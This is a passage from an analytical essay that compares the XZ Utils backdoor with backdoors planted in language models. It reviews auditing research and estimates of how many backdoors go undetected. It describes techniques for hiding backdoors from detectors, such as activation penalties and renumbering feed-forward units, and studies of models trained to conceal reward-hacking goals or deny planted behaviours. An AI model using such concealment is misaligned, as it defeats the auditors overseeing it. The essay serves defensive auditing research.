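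The auditor would still have to notice it. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have to read 16 lists for every layer. The researchers describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

They also tried to hide the backdoors, and each evasion worked against different detection methods. One was to penalise the model during training for giving the payload's words more probability on ordinary prompts. This hid the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text, but hardly affected the comparison of weights. Another was to renumber the units inside each feed-forward block and rearrange the matrices to match. The model still computes exactly the same thing, but almost every weight appears to have changed, which hides the real change from a comparison of weights. Comparisons of activations and outputs were unaffected.

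An auditor could reasonably use both kinds of comparison. Renumbering might itself count as evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning doesn't rearrange a whole network. However, an attacker can also evade the weight comparison by training only the matrices it leaves out, which is normal practice.

### From an odd activation to its cause

Early work on reading activations focused on detecting when a backdoor becomes active. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested linear probes on sleeper agents. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of a model's activations with a threshold. Matsuoka reports that the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of accuracy, even when the researchers had trained them on general pairs of contrasting statements that didn't include the trigger.

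A probe like this could be a good alarm for a model in use. It has nothing to detect during an inspection unless someone supplies the trigger, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues considered the approach unrealistic for scanning unknown models. It also doesn't show what set off the alarm.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a trigger's effect through Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had planted harmless triggers in them. One Latin-sounding phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise.

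They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of the training text. Without the translation requests, they might have mistaken a general French feature for a sign of the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly.

Many of these features did not cause the switch. One feature in an attention block detected the French trigger perfectly, but turning it off didn't reduce French output, and turning it on in ordinary prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, did affect the switch. Turning off a selected set cut French continuations of triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and turning one on in ordinary prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, turning features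 off worked just as well, but turning them on hardly ever produced German.

An auditor who stopped at the attention feature would be like Fedora's developers, who knew the name of the function where the memory errors began but not the file it came from. Antoun and colleagues got further because they could intervene and see what changed, and because they knew the triggers. When they trained the autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases, they still found features that could switch the model into French or German, but they needed triggered prompts to connect those features to the backdoor. A bilingual model is bound to have features for its languages, so finding one would not make an auditor suspicious.

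Li and colleagues also confirmed that certain neurons helped cause a model to answer harmful requests. They searched for strings that made the model answer, then weakened the neurons that reacted most strongly to those strings. Changing 0.1% of the neurons cut the attack's success rate by more than 95% and preserved about 97% of the model's normal performance. This repair is useful even if the search has found a jailbreak instead of the planted trigger, but only for a payload that the defender already expects.

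In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known payload to find an unknown trigger. They took ordinary prompts, calculated what change in the activations would make the payload more likely, and looked for autoencoder features that resembled this change. One of their test models replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. The top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" as the payload. They also recovered a trigger that required both fruit and snow sports. One of them identified a third trigger, about astrology, that a colleague had planted without telling him what it was.

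The same methods failed in more realistic settings. The team fine-tuned a model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They knew that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, but they couldn't recover the connection with peanuts. They also gave an unmodified model the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looked for the concept of Mars, the planet these moons orbit. Mars appeared once among the top ten features, in one layer, alongside unrelated ones.

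Qin, Hua and colleagues call the successes weak evidence, because each model gave one fixed reply and most of these replies hinted at the trigger. The failures are also hard to interpret, because realistic behaviours may be inherently harder to trace or the methods may not have been good enough.

### Could an auditor follow the anomaly?

Freund had a stable baseline, a reason to care, access to the code, and tools for tracing an effect to its cause. Someone auditing a downloaded model may have the weights, the equivalent of the code, but the other three are harder to get.

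The baseline is often missing or uncertain. A company that receives a fine-tuned version of a public model can compare the two. But if the backdoor was planted during pre-training, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, both versions contain it and the comparison won't reveal it, just as two builds from the same XZ archive would have matched. Haselhorst and colleagues can use a less closely related model as the anchor, but this weakens the signal. When they checked two backdoored Qwen models against an anchor from the Llama family, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. Hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten, and a busy auditor might not read further.

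For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches for triggers by looking for words that the fine-tuned weights respond to strongly. It ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. The method had found a word that the model learned to recognise in training, and an auditor without the control would have mistaken this for evidence of a backdoor.

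People may not pursue an anomaly if they do not know what is normal. Freund knew that an idle login server should use almost no processor time, but nobody knows what value a particular activation in a model should have, and every fine-tune changes many of them. In Haselhorst and colleagues' test, the official chat version of Qwen2.5 differed most from its base model on politically sensitive Chinese topics. They concluded that the difference came from later training, but could not tell whether anyone had installed it deliberately. A supplier asked about such a result could offer an innocent explanation, as Jia Tan did for the memory errors, and it would often be true.

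Almost all these methods need access to a model's weights or activations. That condition is the easiest to meet for open models and the hardest for commercial ones. Customers who reach a model only through a company's online service can't use these methods, but the company can, and so can any outside evaluators it gives access to.

### Are laboratory backdoors too easy to find?

The XZ attackers could have written a faster search and avoided the delay. Researchers who plant a backdoor for an experiment have even less reason to be careful, so the detection rates they report may be higher than they would be against real attackers.

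Good evidence supports this objection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 laboratory models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Each model's purpose could be read from its activations even on unrelated text, and the traces masked those of ordinary chat training. The paper concludes that such models are unrealistically easy to read and advises researchers to mix as much unrelated data as they can into the fine-tuning set. Microsoft's test models, which had the trigger in half of their fine-tuning examples, may have had the same problem. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their own backdoors may be easier to find than those of a determined attacker.

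Hiding the backdoor in the Harry Potter model had side effects, but that was a single backdoor and a simple evasion. Petrowitsch and colleagues' renumbering has no such side effects because it leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Evasion is more likely to have side effects if an auditor uses several unrelated methods, since the attacker then has to evade all of them without knowing which ones to expect.

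Another reply is that real attackers make mistakes too. Despite its patience, the XZ group released a backdoor that caused memory errors and slow logins, so a detector that finds only careless work would have found it. This is a fair argument for running the scanners, though it doesn't help estimate how many careful attackers they would miss.

An attacker can penalise a model's activations or renumber its units to hide the side effects of a planted behaviour only if they control the training run or the finished weights. Someone who only contributes documents can't do either, but can still vary the trigger's wording and add near misses to make the trigger more precise.

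Evidence is scarcest for backdoors that enter through pre-training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the attacker had used fine-tuning, and so did Petrowitsch and colleagues, who also assumed that the original model was clean. Gaperon is closer to the pre-training case, because triggered examples made up roughly 0.02% of its training mixture. Antoun and colleagues traced its backdoors in detail, but they had the trigger phrases from the start.

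## What one lucky discovery says about backdoors not found

Researchers who plant a backdoor in a test model can count how often a detector misses it. Nobody can measure the miss rate for backdoors that real attackers plant, because the only known cases are the ones somebody found. XZ is among the best documented of these cases, and people have drawn opposite lessons from it.

### Openness or luck

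A co-founder of Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, argues in *is xz actually an open source success story* that "xz shows the open source model working", because an outsider could inspect the code, identify the problem and disclose it. The co-founder adds that similar sabotage by an employee of a commercial software company would have been far less likely to come to light before it did damage. In *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094*, written for OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, Arasaratnam, Pursell and colleagues (2024) also credit openness with the quick response. They add that distributions try new packages in their experimental versions first, which kept the backdoor away from most users.

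Freund was less reassured. In *Why Near-Miss Cyberattack Put US Officials and Tech Industry on Edge*, Satter (2024) quotes him as saying "We got unreasonably lucky here" and warning that nobody could count on such luck in future. Because finding this backdoor took so much luck, Bruce Schneier believes that similar operations have succeeded before (*XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier on Security, 2024).

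Openness explains how Freund traced a busy login server to an altered build script within days, but not why he was watching the server. None of the planned checks had raised an alarm. The staged releases limited the harm only because he found the backdoor while it was still in the experimental versions. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* accepts that one person watching was enough, but suggests that many projects have nobody watching.

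When Bryan Cantrill and Adam Leventhal interviewed Freund on their podcast, Oxide and Friends (Leventhal and Cantrill (2024)), Cantrill suggested a closer link between openness and the discovery. He thought that working in public had forced the attackers into elaborate concealment, which might have caused the heavy processor use. Freund disagreed. He said that hiding the build code had no effect on the backdoor's speed, and that the attackers could probably have put that code in the repository without anyone noticing. The delay came from disguising the function names inside the compiled library, which made every comparison slow. An attacker would have had the same reason to disguise them in a closed product.

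### Would somebody else have found it?

If the XZ backdoor would have been found within a few months anyway, Freund's luck affected only the date. He described several coincidences. He happened to be measuring performance for that PostgreSQL release, whereas for others he had mostly reviewed code. His server had slow processor cores, which exaggerated the delay. He had also turned off password logins. He told Leventhal and Cantrill that if they had been on, he could plausibly have blamed the processor use on ordinary password checking.

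A list like this can mislead, though, because almost any discovery looks improbable when recounted in full. The relevant figure is the chance that anybody would have found the backdoor by any route. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each would give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded.

The Valgrind memory errors that both Freund and Fedora's developers saw are the best evidence that the backdoor could have been found another way. According to Freund, the errors appeared on Fedora because it had just begun compiling programs with frame pointers, which help tools trace function calls, and the backdoor was written for a memory layout without them. When he reread his own Valgrind report, he concluded that it had contained enough to expose the backdoor.

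But nobody had followed it up. Fedora had turned off ifunc to stop the errors, and Jones (2024) later explained that this had also disabled the backdoor, because the injection script skips any build without ifunc. By then Fedora 40 was frozen for its beta release and kept the workaround, so it "got lucky". Fedora 41, still in development, moved to version 5.6.1 and turned ifunc back on. Jones doubted that even days of inspecting the release archive would have revealed the problem. Version 5.6.1 had removed the memory errors on 9 March, nineteen days before Freund warned Debian, so the errors were already becoming less likely to lead anyone to the backdoor.

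The planned change to systemd is even weaker evidence. With the change, systemd would load liblzma only when it needed to decompress something, so the login server would not normally load it. But the developer proposed this to shrink the files that Linux loads at start-up, as Solar Designer, who runs the security mailing list, pointed out in Freund's thread.

The change would have made the backdoor harmless for a time but also harder to find. The malicious code would have stayed in liblzma, but with no login server to attach to, it would no longer have caused the delay that Freund noticed. Jia Tan would still have been a trusted maintainer, and on 20 March Collin had proposed also listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the XZ code in the Linux kernel.

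Another route into the login server might have existed. Lennart Poettering, systemd's lead developer, warned that a different library, libselinux, could load liblzma. Solar Designer checked a few systems and found that it didn't, but thought others might differ. A participant on a Fedora mailing list (2024) complained that loading libraries on demand makes it harder to tell which programs use them.

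Freund doubted that the backdoor would have stayed hidden for years, but said he wavered on this. He thought that if the attackers had cut the delay to a few milliseconds in the next version, the most likely way to find the backdoor would have been by investigating a break-in that used it. FireEye found SUNBURST in roughly this way, about nine months after the first infected update. The evidence that someone would probably have found the XZ backdoor eventually is much stronger than the evidence that they would have found it soon.

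### Estimating how many remain hidden

At the end of his analysis of the XZ scripts on gynvael.coldwind.pl, the security researcher Gynvael Coldwind wondered how much else remains undiscovered if people found this backdoor by accident. A backdoor becomes known only if something about it, or about how its owner uses it, attracts attention, and this selection effect makes attackers look more careless than they are. The XZ backdoor caused memory errors and slow logins, and the SolarWinds attackers stole from a security company. A backdoor that ran cleanly and that its owner used sparingly would be missing from the record.

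A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose attackers have planted N backdoors and investigators have the same probability, p, of finding each one. On average they will find Np. If they have found one, the natural estimate comes from setting Np = 1:

N = 1/p, of which (1 − p)/p are still hidden.

| Chance of finding each backdoor (p) | Estimated number planted | Estimated number still hidden |
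|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 |

The 0.11 in the top row means that about one backdoor stays hidden for every nine that investigators find. Schneier's argument belongs near the bottom of the table, because if finding a backdoor takes a lot of luck, p is low.

We can't tell from one discovery which row is right. If there are ten backdoors and p is 0.1, the chance that investigators find exactly one is 39%. If there are 100 and p is 0.01, the chance is nearly the same, 37%, but 99 backdoors remain hidden instead of nine.

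Even if we knew the probability p of discovering any given backdoor, a single discovery would be consistent with a wide range of totals, including XZ being the only one. If attackers planted N backdoors and each is discovered independently, the chance of exactly one discovery is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). With p at 0.1, this is 10% if they planted one backdoor, 39% if they planted ten and 14% if they planted 30.

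#### When some are easier to find

The calculation assumes that all backdoors are equally easy to find, which is certainly false. Suppose attackers have planted ten careless backdoors, each with a 90% chance of discovery, and ten careful ones, each with a 10% chance. Investigators would typically find nine careless ones and one careful one, leaving one careless and nine careful ones hidden. The average chance of discovery among the ten they found is 0.82, and anyone who used that figure for p would estimate that only about two remained hidden.

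It also assumes that one discovery doesn't affect the chance of another. After XZ, people knew what to look for. On 15 April 2024, two open-source foundations warned of a "failed credible takeover attempt" (relayed by Openwall, 2024). An expert in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) suspected that similar cases came to light more because analysts were now looking than because XZ had inspired imitators. If so, p rose after XZ, and a later run of discoveries would not mean that attackers had become more active.

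Backdoors may not be planted independently of one another either. Freund suspected that a group willing to spend years on XZ had also tried to gain control of other projects, and might have dropped those attempts once XZ gave it a way into the login server. Many attempts could then have produced a single backdoor. He also looked for other malicious uses of the linker feature that the XZ code had exploited, and found little. This result is mildly reassuring about copies of this technique but provides almost no evidence about others.

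Scoring projects for risk can't show how often a search for backdoors would succeed. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) rated 66 important Debian packages on conditions that helped Jia Tan, such as unreadable test files, weak review and easy promotion to maintainer. The scores could help an investigator decide where to look first, but a project with a poor score may contain no backdoor.

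### Planting faults to measure the search

A seeded test estimates p directly. The organisers plant faults, let reviewers or detectors search as they normally would, and measure the share found. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of p is 0.6. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.81, which corresponds to between about one and seven hidden faults for every four found.

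#### The Linux experiment

The best-known attempt to do this in open-source software went badly. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send the Linux kernel's developers small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced vulnerabilities. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". They planned to point out the flaw in any patch a developer approved by email, and to supply a correct patch before anyone merged the flawed one. Their 2021 paper presented three such patches as evidence that reviewers could miss planted vulnerabilities.

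The reviewers had not agreed to take part. In April 2021, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones to re-examine them. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then reviewed the university's past patches, which took volunteers a lot of time, and found most of them sound. The board also disputed the paper's result, reporting that developers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches.

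Three patches would have been too few to estimate the detection rate precisely anyway. At 95% confidence, the true rate could have been as high as 63% if reviewers had missed all three, and as low as 37% if they had caught all three.

A project could run a larger test with its reviewers' consent, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. Someone outside the review team would have to know which patches were planted and be able to stop those patches. Reviewers who expected a test might read more carefully, so the test would probably overstate how much they normally catch, but this is a much smaller problem than deceiving volunteers.

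#### Tests on trained models

Seeding is easier with models, because researchers can plant a behaviour in a copy that nobody uses. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, did this on a large scale in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019. In the first round, teams practised on 1,000 image classifiers, half of which contained a backdoor, and NIST scored their detectors on separate, held-back models. Clean models are needed to measure false alarms, because a detector that flagged every model would also find every backdoor.

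*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a programme that began with detection and later put more emphasis on mitigation, which means removing a backdoor or weakening its effect. The report says that both tasks are difficult and need more research. Detection was therefore still not routine after years of dedicated work on models seeded with backdoors.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training, including by exploiting errors in their scoring, and to conceal this aim. Four teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified the aim, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

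All four teams examined the same model, so the result doesn't mean that p is 0.75. It is more useful as evidence about the effect of access, though it compares only one team with three. The conditions were also favourable, since someone who downloads a model can usually examine its weights but rarely gets its training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many more models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, with four copies for each of 14 behaviours. These included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the copies not to admit the behaviour when asked. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right. It did this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

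The table shows some of the results. The last column applies (1 − p)/p to each success rate.

| What the agent could use | Success rate | Misses for each success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% | 1.8 |
| Chat, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% | 2.2 |
| Chat, plus activations adjusted towards honesty | 22.3% | 3.5 |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes openings for the suspect's answers | 51.6% | 0.9 |
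| Chat, plus a second model that writes passages for the suspect to continue | 58.0% | 0.7 |

These figures are probably too high for secret backdoors. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers, so the agent could find them without guessing a trigger. It also started with the information that there was something to find, and only one of its ten guesses had to be right. Since every model had a planted behaviour, the test didn't measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

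Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Using chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With the records of test conversations, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41. An auditor who picked one method by its average score would miss behaviours that another method finds easily.

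### Are planted cases too easy?

The main objection to seeded tests is that a patient attacker's backdoor would probably be harder to find than a laboratory one, so the tests would overestimate p and underestimate how much remains hidden.

AuditBench provides evidence for this. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it and by training on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts for the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% for the models trained on conversations. Changing the training method therefore raised the number of misses per success from about 0.2 to 2.2, though nobody was trying to defeat that particular tool. Marks and colleagues also used documents, so their model may have been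 easier to audit than one trained on conversations.

One reply is that a seeded test can still set an upper limit on a method's detection rate. If a method finds 58% of behaviours that are easier to detect than an attacker's, it should find no more than 58% of the attacker's. Poor results are therefore more informative than good ones, because a detector that misses half the easy cases is unlikely to catch careful work, but one that finds them all may still miss it.

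Researchers can also make the planted cases harder to detect and measure how quickly detection gets worse. Sheshadri and colleagues penalised some models for admitting their behaviour, which made them harder to audit. A more demanding test would have one team try to defeat the detectors while keeping its methods secret from the team that builds them. The organisers should report separate results for attackers who only contribute training data and attackers who control the weights. Even then, the test would cover only the tricks the attacking team thought of, and a larger test would not help with the provably undetectable backdoors.

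A good test also has to include the people or agents who use the detector. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced useful evidence on their own often failed to help the agent using them. The agent sometimes hardly used the tools, sometimes couldn't pick out the important results, and sometimes had the right evidence but drew no conclusion from it. Fedora's developers had the same trouble with Valgrind's report, but a test that scored only the tool would have counted the report as a success.
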